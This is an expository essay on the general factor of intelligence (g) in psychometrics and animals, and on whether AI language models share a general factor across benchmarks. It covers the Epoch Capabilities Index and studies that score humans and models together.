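Spearman's model splits each test score into a part that depends on a general factor, *g*, and a part specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Classics and music, for instance, should correlate at 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62, and the boys' scores correlated at 0.63. Six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06, so a single factor understandably looked convincing.

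Another common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. Suppose *k* tests all correlate at *r*, and each has a variance of 1, so the total variance is *k*. The best sum then gives every test the same weight, 1/√*k*, which makes the squared weights add up to 1. The tests' own variances contribute 1 to the variance of the sum, and the correlations between them contribute (*k* − 1)*r*. The first component's share of the total is therefore

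(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The share of variance explained by the first principal component is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 67 per cent for three tests and 55 per cent for ten. Three unrelated tests would still give 33 per cent.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same methods to AI models, reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human test batteries. With ten equally correlated tests, that range implies correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56, so the correlation of 0.5 in the earlier dominance calculation is realistic for people.

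Extracting a general factor adds no evidence beyond the correlations between tests. Kovacs and Conway point out that if all the correlations are positive, algebra guarantees a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Better evidence that *g* reflects more than the choice of tests in one battery comes from work cited by Krakauer, in which independently built batteries yielded general factors that correlated above 0.95. *g* also predicts job performance, educational attainment and health.

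### Broad and narrow abilities

A single factor doesn't account for all the correlations among test scores. Vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, the ability to picture how an object would look if it were turned. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a set of separate "primary mental abilities" with no general factor above them. But these abilities correlate with one another, so later researchers added a general factor above them.

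John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor studies arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and *g* at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they acquire through learning. *g* summarises the correlations among the broad abilities. A model with correlated broad abilities and no *g* usually describes the same scores equally well, so including *g* is partly a choice about how to present the data. Carroll's hierarchy and earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which some researchers have also based scores for AGI.

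The psychologist Howard Gardner went further than Thurstone. In 1983 he proposed seven largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising things in nature. Test scores show that at least the more academic ones are not independent. Vocabulary correlates with mental rotation, and in Spearman's table music correlates with Classics at 0.63 and with maths at 0.51. These correlations allow for individual exceptions, such as the best musician in the school, who Spearman noted was far from standing high intellectually.

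Gardner's claim that the abilities are separate in the brain has more support. Brain damage can impair spatial abilities while sparing verbal ones, or the reverse. Separate brain systems can still produce correlated scores if, for example, good schooling or health improves both. The evidence against independence is also weaker for dancing and self-knowledge, which standard test batteries hardly cover.

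### Explanations of the general factor

The simplest explanation of the general factor is that people differ in one underlying capacity that every test draws on. Spearman called it mental energy. Arthur Jensen later proposed that it was the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck that it was the efficiency of neural transmission. If this capacity accounts for half of the variance in scores on every test, and the rest is specific to each test, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

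Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that no such capacity is necessary. Suppose the mind has 10,000 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on 5,000 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 2,500 processes. If every process contributes equally, the correlation between the tests equals the shared fraction, 2,500/5,000, or 0.5 again. Analysing the scores would reveal a strong general factor, even though the processes are unrelated.

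In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed mutualism in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. In this model, abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. They compare the mind to a lake, where the parts of the ecosystem support one another. If a survey found that lakes with clearer water also had more fish and plants, ecologists wouldn't have to assume a general factor of lake quality to explain it. Likewise, a larger vocabulary may help a child reason, and better reasoning may help her work out what new words mean.

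Let *x* be the level of her vocabulary, *y* the level of her reasoning, *K* the limit that vocabulary would reach on its own, and *a* its growth rate. With only these two abilities, the model for vocabulary is

d*x*/d*t* = *ax*(1 − *x*/*K*) + *acxy*/*K*

The first term describes growth that levels off at *K*. The second adds the help from reasoning, with strength *c*. Growth stops when *x* = *K* + *cy*. Reasoning follows the same kind of equation, with its own limit *L*, and stops growing when *y* = *L* + *cx*. Solving both equations gives *x* = (*K* + *cL*)/(1 − *c*²) and *y* = (*L* + *cK*)/(1 − *c*²), so the final level of each ability depends on both limits. If the limits vary independently across children and have equal variance, the final levels correlate at 2*c*/(1 + *c*²). A *c* of 0.27 is enough to produce a correlation of 0.5.

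Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory refines Thomson's explanation. Most tests draw on executive processes, such as keeping information in mind and controlling attention, while only similar tests draw on the same specialised processes. The shared executive processes make all the correlations positive, and the specialised ones make similar tests cluster, meaning they correlate more strongly with each other (Burgoyne et al., 2022). Thomson's random sampling doesn't predict this clustering without further assumptions.

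Correlations alone can't distinguish these explanations. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues note that mutualism with equally strong links implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Kovacs and Conway cite a proof that no statistical method can distinguish Thomson's model from one with *g*. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as evidence from brain injuries or changes over time.

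The brain injuries are evidence against a single capacity that people use for every task, since damage to it should impair everything. Jensen and Eysenck used the same kind of evidence against Thomson's theory, which they argued also predicts general impairment. They also objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, while scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks are obviously similar. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust. The search for a physical basis of *g* has made limited progress. The integrity of the brain's white matter, one of the more promising candidates, explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in the general factor.

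Mutualism has some direct support. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than either a *g* model or a model in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. The result is hard to explain with a single fixed capacity, but it covers only two abilities and a short period of development.

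The explanations also differ on what an IQ score is. On the single-capacity view, it is like a temperature reading, in that several thermometers give similar readings because the temperature causes all of them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that it is an index, like an economic index that summarises many prices or sales figures without causing any of them. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, a reply to their theory, suggests that *g* may be an index of many biological properties and yet a real cause at the psychological level. More than one mechanism probably contributes to the general factor, because tests that draw on a single process seem impossible to build, and it would be surprising if growing abilities never helped each other.

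### Differences between people

Whatever causes it, *g* describes how people differ from one another. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor collision with Earth. She would still have abilities and limitations, but she would not have a *g*, because a correlation can only be calculated across at least two people whose scores differ. Test scores show that someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be good at mental rotation, but not that he uses the same ability for both. Jensen, one of the strongest defenders of *g*, agreed that it is not a mental process and that researchers can discover a factor only by observing a number of people.

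An IQ score likewise gives a position in a population. By convention, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, which measures spread, is 15. A score of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average, or roughly the top 2 per cent, not 30 per cent more intelligence. *Superintelligence FAQ* uses an invented scale that puts Einstein at 200 and a rat at 10. On a normal curve, only about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200 or more. The rat's 10 can't be read this way, because rats were never part of the population that defines the average.

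To compare members of different populations, a test must have measurement invariance: its scores must reflect the same ability in the same way in each. In Spearman's model, each score has the form

score = *A* + *B* × ability + a remainder

Here *A* is the expected score for someone of average ability, and *B* is how much the score rises with ability. Both must be the same in the two groups. Suppose a psychologist gives an English vocabulary test to adults in Leeds and Lyon. *A* will be lower in Lyon, because the people there grew up speaking French. Yet the test might correlate with other tests just as strongly in Lyon as in Leeds, since subtracting the same number from everyone's score doesn't change a correlation. Even a clear general factor within each city would therefore not justify ranking one city's residents against the other's.

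Invariance can fail even between generations in the same country. IQ scores rose over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but the gains varied widely between tests. Kovacs and Conway report gains as high as 15 points per generation on tests such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete patterns of shapes. Scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century.

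Raven's test and vocabulary both have loadings of around 0.8, so if a rise in *g* alone had produced a 15-point gain on Raven's, vocabulary should also have gained about 15 points. It gained far less, so at least one of the tests can't reflect *g* in the same way in both generations. How much smarter the grandchildren appear depends on which test the psychologist uses.

The gap between a person and a machine is much wider. A phone can repeat a million digits, but correlations among people's test scores are no reason to expect it to do well on a vocabulary test, just as they are no reason to expect the chess engine to do well at science.

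### General factors in animals

Researchers have looked for *g* in other species by giving many animals of one species the same set of tasks. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds, typically accounting for around 40 per cent of the variance. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, studied cotton-top tamarins, a small monkey, because most earlier comparisons concerned rodents or differences between larger groups of animals. A similar percentage in animals and people need not reflect a similar mechanism, because animals may do well across the tasks by learning associations quickly, while people may rely more on finding rules.

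A general factor within each species doesn't rank the species either. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* uses *g* for differences within a species and *G* for differences between species. Suppose that every jay remembers more hiding places and solves fewer puzzles than any parrot, but within each species the birds with better memories solve more puzzles. Memory and puzzle-solving then correlate positively within each species, but can correlate negatively when a researcher pools all the birds.

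Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the animal evidence in 2017, including the long dispute over whether such correlations come from general intelligence. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the dominant approach in comparative psychology, which treats intelligence as a general capacity that differs between species by degree. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) reject the single scale in the subtitle of *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, "There Is Not 'One Cognition'".

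The psychologist Euan Macphail had taken the opposite position in the 1980s, that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence at all. He attributed apparent differences to what he called contextual variables. For example, a fish might fail a memory task because it can't see the signal well, isn't hungry enough to work for the reward or can't easily make the required movement. The idea met with a hostile reception. In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) recall one commentary that called it an epitaph for the field.

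Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute, because a critic can always suggest another contextual variable that the experimenter failed to control. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, accept part of it. They find no differences in kind among non-human vertebrates, but they do find differences in degree, mainly in how much an experimenter must allow for contextual variables before an animal succeeds. On that view, a monkey that solves a task under almost any conditions outranks a fish that needs a specially designed tank, though someone who regards the tank as merely a fair test for a fish would call the two animals equal.

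## Whether AI models share a general factor

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the pattern is stronger than it is among people. Researchers measure it by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, then applying the calculations psychologists use to estimate *g*. The result supports a rough ranking of language models. But part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones and small models with large ones, and the correlation provides very little evidence about other kinds of machines.

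### The positive manifold among language models

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. This factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it general achievement rather than intelligence. They thought it resembled crystallised knowledge and found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

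Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a far larger sample of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard of models that anyone can download. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 19 tasks in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces. The average correlation between scores on two tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that both involve looking up details in a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sport and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11.

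More recent models show the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a commercial leaderboard in July 2026. Each entry is a configuration, meaning one model at one reasoning-effort setting. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. The first principal component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people.

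Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. They used the same leaderboard as Zhu, so this is only partly independent support. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent on a different dataset.

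A model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another almost as well when the two cover different subjects as when they cover the same subject. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories.

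Correlations this high make the choice of weights less important. If three abilities correlate with one another at 0.68, then under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for weighted scores, equal weights and weights of 0.8/0.1/0.1 rank a random pair of models in the same order about 89 per cent of the time.

### What inflates the factor

A sample that mixes old and new models can show a positive correlation between abilities even if they trade off against each other. Suppose one old model scores 20 on maths and 40 on coding, and another scores 40 on maths and 20 on coding. One new model scores 60 on maths and 80 on coding, and another scores 80 on maths and 60 on coding. Within each generation, the model that is better at maths is worse at coding. But across all four models the two subjects correlate at 0.6, because both new models score higher than both old ones in both subjects.

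Real samples cover a much wider range than this. One of Epoch AI's sets of scores runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will come in the same order on almost any benchmark. The order can vary more between benchmarks when the models were all released within a year or so.

Size has a similar effect. The models on Kearns's leaderboard range from under 1 billion parameters to over 140 billion, and the largest tend to beat the smallest at most tasks. The leaderboard's 4,576 entries also share only 64 architectures, so they are not 4,576 independent observations.

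Krakauer describes two further differences from human testing. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so scores on different benchmarks may correlate because of shared data. For example, a model trained on more of the web will probably know more law and more chemistry, even if knowing law doesn't help with chemistry. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and they try to raise all of those scores with each release. Krakauer doesn't measure how much either difference adds to the correlations.

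The choice of benchmarks also affects the correlations between scores. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, can't correlate with anything, so researchers drop it and look for one that separates current models. BIG-Bench Hard includes only tasks on which no earlier language model had beaten the average human rater. It is hard to say whether this selection raises or lowers the correlations, but the tests in these studies are not a random sample of mental work.

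### Adjusting for size and release date

Age creates the same problem when psychologists test children. If they gave the same tests to everyone from 5 to 15, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at nearly everything. Psychologists can avoid this by comparing each child with others of the same age. For language models, researchers predict each score from the model's size or release date, subtract the prediction, and correlate what is left.

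| | Sample | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The three rows measure different things. If every pair of Kearns's tasks correlated equally, correlations of 0.64 and 0.48 would mean that the first component accounts for about 66 and 51 per cent of the variance. The second figure is in the human range. Zhu's percentages refer only to common variance, the variance that benchmarks share, and they depend on how many factors the researcher extracts. Zhu extracted three for this calculation. With one factor, the share would be 100 per cent by definition.

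In each case a substantial general factor remains, but its size is uncertain. Before the analysis, Zhu predicted that adjusting for date would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9, and Zhu reports the prediction as failed. The 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points.

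The adjustment can also remove too much or too little. Subtracting the trend over time removes some of the real progress in newer models, as Zhu acknowledges. But parameter count doesn't include the amount or quality of a model's training data. In Kearns's sample, model size explains 52 per cent of the variance on one task but only 12 per cent on another. Some of the remaining correlation may come from differences in scale that parameter counts don't capture.

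The adjustment removes the progress that matters when ranking GPT-2 against a model from 2026, so the unadjusted figures suit that comparison better. The adjusted figures are more useful to a company choosing between two models released in the same month.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size, but his evidence for this is weaker. Size accounts for a little under half of the variance in the factor. The dominant factor had 72 per cent of the common variance, but when he fits his own model, which includes size, two large factors replace it, with 41 and 36 per cent. This model also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0 and 100 per cent. When he rescales the scores but leaves size out, the two largest factors have 41 and 37 per cent. So the rescaling seems to have split the factor, and including size made almost no difference.

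### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose, then fell as developers stopped building models in the same way. He divided models into four periods and analysed each separately. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80 per cent in the next period and 64 per cent among models from September 2024 onwards. The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

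The 64 per cent comes from just four models, which is far too few. If four models take two unrelated benchmarks, and the scores follow a bell curve, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The average squared correlation is then 1/3. For *k* benchmarks, the first component's share is never less than

(1 + (*k* − 1) × average squared correlation) / *k*

With four benchmarks, this comes to (1 + 3 × 1/3) / 4, or one half. The first component of four completely unrelated benchmarks would therefore account for more than 50 per cent of the variance on average. A share of 64 per cent is poor evidence either that a general factor exists or that one has weakened. Krakauer himself notes that the standard test can't be applied to this period.

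Krakauer's better evidence uses five benchmarks and two periods with seven models each, in which the share falls from 92 to 77 per cent. Both figures are well above what random scores would produce, but he doesn't test whether they differ from each other. The later models may also have been closer together in overall ability, which would lower the correlations even if nothing else had changed. In a separate test, he finds a turning point in early 2024. However, this test adds models one at a time, so each sample is almost identical to the one before, and he warns that it can't cleanly separate a change in structure from a trend over time.

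In Zhu's analysis of a leaderboard captured in mid-2026, the first component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance, which doesn't suggest that the factor later collapsed. But the benchmarks are different, so this figure can't be compared directly with Krakauer's.

Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off once he removes the general component. Seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows arithmetically from removing the component. The general component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it makes a model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and if some are high, others have to be low. Five quantities that vary equally and always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4, whatever they measure.

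Competition maths still correlates with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with coding at 0.53. These correlations look like the clustering that led psychologists to put broad abilities below *g*, although 19 models is a small sample for inferring a hierarchy.

### One factor or several

Researchers disagree about how many factors explain the scores, partly because they count factors by different rules. Most use parallel analysis, which generates random scores for the same number of models and tests and keeps only components larger than those in the random data. By this rule, Kearns keeps five factors, Haznitrama and colleagues keep one, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* allows up to three. Aviya Maimon and colleagues, using looser rules, found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

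Zhu also keeps one component, but parallel analysis makes it hard for a second to qualify when the first is so large. If each of the twelve benchmarks has a variance of 1, the total is 12. The first component accounts for 9.53, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven components. The second accounts for 0.91, below the 1.57 that parallel analysis requires. Zhu partly attributes the result to the small sample, but a larger one would not have helped much. Even with infinitely many models, the threshold would fall only to 1, so the second component would still have to account for more than 40 per cent of the remaining variance.

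Zhu therefore added a test based on prediction to find out whether the four benchmarks that represent paid work measure anything that the other eight don't. One of these economic benchmarks, GDPval, consists of tasks from professional jobs. Another, Terminal-Bench, requires a model to do work on a computer by typing commands.

The economic benchmarks don't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. They do cluster if one extracts three factors anyway, but the three are strongly correlated and the estimates are imprecise.

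To test prediction, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1 per cent of the variance in the hidden economic scores, and three factors explained 80.8 per cent. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.019 to 0.055, so the improvement is small but probably real. It appeared with linear methods, which predict from a weighted sum. With methods based on decision trees, the simple average did better, but these methods predicted the economic scores less accurately overall.

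The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the improvement on the economic benchmarks is not evidence of a separate ability to do paid work. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three could still be used to predict it. Hiding all four together would be a harder test. Most likely, a single average captures most of what distinguishes these models but loses a little information about nearly every benchmark.

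### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this single dimension to give each model one capability score, estimated from many benchmarks, even though few models have been tested on the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

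Their equation for the score of one model on one benchmark is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the model is expected to score 50 per cent. The slope, α, controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. It is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, because models of very different capability will all get some of them right. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so an extra unit of capability changes the score little on a benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard for the model.

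In the paper's estimates, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts σ(3 × −0.4), or 23 per cent, for GPT-4 and σ(3 × 0.65), or 88 per cent, for GPT-5. If the slope were 6, the predictions would be 8 and 98 per cent.

A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. It resembles item response theory, a family of methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The main difference is that Ho and colleagues use a model's average score on each benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

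The data don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. The predictions stay the same if 5 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

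The ECI is therefore meant to be an interval scale. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the spacing depends on the shape of σ, and a different curve could change the distances between models without changing their order.

The method also assumes that one number per model is enough. Ho and colleagues say this is not strictly true, but they made the assumption for simplicity. The method's predictions explained an average of 81 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, just as the examiner's chess mark counted for more when she split chess into four papers.

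Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern by developer. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines whether the scores behind the index have a second dimension. The first principal component explains about half the variance, and all the benchmarks listed for it have positive weights of similar size. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Its weights are positive for tests of working independently on a computer and negative for video understanding, a visual physics test and very hard maths problems.

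This component is called Claudiness because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models. The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. A colleague of the author's identified the component at a glance as "Claude". The pattern probably reflects Anthropic's priorities, since the company had concentrated on coding and on agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

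Many scores were missing from the analysis, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which could make similar models look more alike than they are. But Ho and colleagues found much the same specialisation in the errors of the index without filling any gaps. Their data come from almost the same source, so the agreement mainly shows that the filled-in scores didn't create the pattern.

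Epoch AI uses Claudiness to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and a developer has to work on each one. Scores would then rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to build them.

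These explanations parallel the dispute over *g*, in which a single capacity or many separate processes can produce the same correlations. Benchmark scores alone can't settle the question for AI models either. The history of AI offers examples of both specialised and general abilities. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, could only play Go. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks.

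Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because in the deep world Anthropic's work on coding agents should also have made its models exceptional at advanced maths, and it did not. Epoch AI suggests a stronger test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained models for and see whether scores on it correlate with general capability.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices as images, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on general benchmarks. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. When they combined the matrices with tests of spatial working memory and of adapting to changing rules, the total score correlated with general capability at 0.86. One strange result from a small sample is not enough to settle whether AI models share a general factor.

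### Adding a specialist to the sample

All these studies sampled language models. Some also accept images, but all can read a question and write an answer. A chess engine can't take an exam in graduate science, and neither can AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A general factor among language models therefore doesn't show where either program would rank.

Adding one narrow system can greatly change the correlation between two subjects. Suppose five chatbots score (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5) on chess and science. The correlation is 1, and one number is enough to give both of a chatbot's scores. If we add a chess engine that scores (10, 0), the correlation drops to about −0.25. Using ranks instead of scores reduces the effect, because the engine's 10 counts only as first place, but the rank correlation still falls from 1 to about 0.14.

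One specialist has little effect on the correlation in a large sample. With twenty chatbots at each of the five levels and a single engine, the correlation is still 0.79, the same as the average in Zhu's data. A single score would badly misrepresent the engine, even though the correlation alone suggests that one number summarises all 101 systems well. The engine's average is 5, the same as that of the best chatbots, although it has no ability in science.

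The ECI equation has the same problem. It predicts that a model will score above 50 per cent on any benchmark whose difficulty is below the model's capability, *C*. Suppose that chess at world-champion level is harder than a school science test. The engine's near-perfect chess requires *C* to be above the difficulty of chess, but its zero in science requires *C* to be below the difficulty of the science test. No value of *C* can satisfy both, so the best fit would be a compromise that predicts both scores badly.

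Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate versions of the index for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can score higher on one of these than on the general index. A chess engine would not appear on the general index, because a model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included.

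## Scoring people and machines together

The most direct way to test whether people and language models fit on one scale is to include groups of people in the calculation as if they were AI models. One attempt, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, extends the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one capability value and each benchmark one difficulty value. Epoch AI acknowledges that an ECI value is abstract on its own. If a group of chemists also had a value, readers could interpret a model's value by comparing the two.

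The lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and sorted the people into four tiers. Average humans are crowd workers and other non-specialists. Skilled generalists have an advanced education, but not in the field the benchmark covers. Domain experts are PhD-level specialists in that field, and top performers are elite individuals such as Olympiad medallists. The tiers ranked in the expected order, with capability scores of 0.55, 1.54, 2.54 and 4.53. (The lab moved the zero of the scale, so its values differ slightly from those of Ho and colleagues.) Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 2.54, the same as the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81.

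To get this order, the lab first removed eight of the 38 benchmarks. These included several tests of common sense and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. People find these tests easy, but AI models long did poorly on them. With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans ranked above domain experts.

Part of the problem was missing data, because researchers mostly give average people easy tests and experts hard ones. When the lab filled in perfect scores for generalists and experts on tests where average people score nearly perfectly, most expert groups moved back above average people, but average people still ranked higher than the lab thought they should.

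The other problem, which more data would not remove, is that people and many models differ on which tests are harder. Graduates in science and technology solve 98 per cent of the ARC-AGI puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, people with or pursuing PhDs in other fields score 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The ECI equation predicts a score above 50 per cent only when the test-taker's capability exceeds the test's difficulty, so the puzzles must have a lower difficulty than the science test to fit these people's scores. Many models have passed the science test and failed the puzzles, and fitting their scores requires the science test to have the lower difficulty. The equation cannot fit both groups because it gives each test a single difficulty.

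### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a version with nine human tiers, including committees and two groups of high-school students, and four abilities for each test-taker. The expected score is

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

The θs are the test-taker's four abilities, the *a*s are the benchmark's weights on them, and *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. The floor, *c*, is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 for a multiple-choice test with four options per question. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI.

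An example with two abilities shows how this resolves the contradiction. Suppose a puzzle test has a weight of 2 on the first ability and 0 on the second, a four-option science test has weights of 0 and 2, and both tests have a difficulty of 0. A person with abilities of 1 and −1 should score 88 per cent on the puzzles and 34 per cent on science. A model with abilities of −1 and 1 should score 12 per cent on the puzzles and 91 per cent on science.

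The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than a single index did. The improvement was about 1,000 on the logarithmic measure the lab used, with a standard error of 33. Most of the scores come from AI models, so some of the improvement must reflect differences between models, such as the Claude models' strength in coding. But the result is consistent with the argument about puzzles and science questions, and it is good evidence that a single number isn't enough when the data include people.

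The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Main benchmarks | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test (VPCT) | Probably above average humans, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Probably above every human tier |
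| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar tests | Unknown, because nobody has given these tests to recent models |

On this evidence, neither people nor current models dominate, since no human tier or model leads on everything the other group does. The placements within each row are much less certain than the general pattern.

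Only 6 per cent of the possible test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation settled on two different sets of abilities, so the lab added two assumptions. The first is that new releases in a model family should usually improve on older ones, although the scores can override this assumption. The second is fixed and imposes weak dominance between many of the human tiers: a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at all four abilities, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The calculation therefore could not have rated an expert below a generalist at puzzles.

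For the table's first row, fluid intelligence, the lab's list of human scores has none for domain experts on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. The experts' lead over AI models comes largely from the assumption that they match the skilled generalists, who did take one of these tests. The evidence for the third row is weaker still, because the list has no human scores at all for the three benchmarks that define agentic capabilities. People's position there depends on other benchmarks that draw partly on the same ability.

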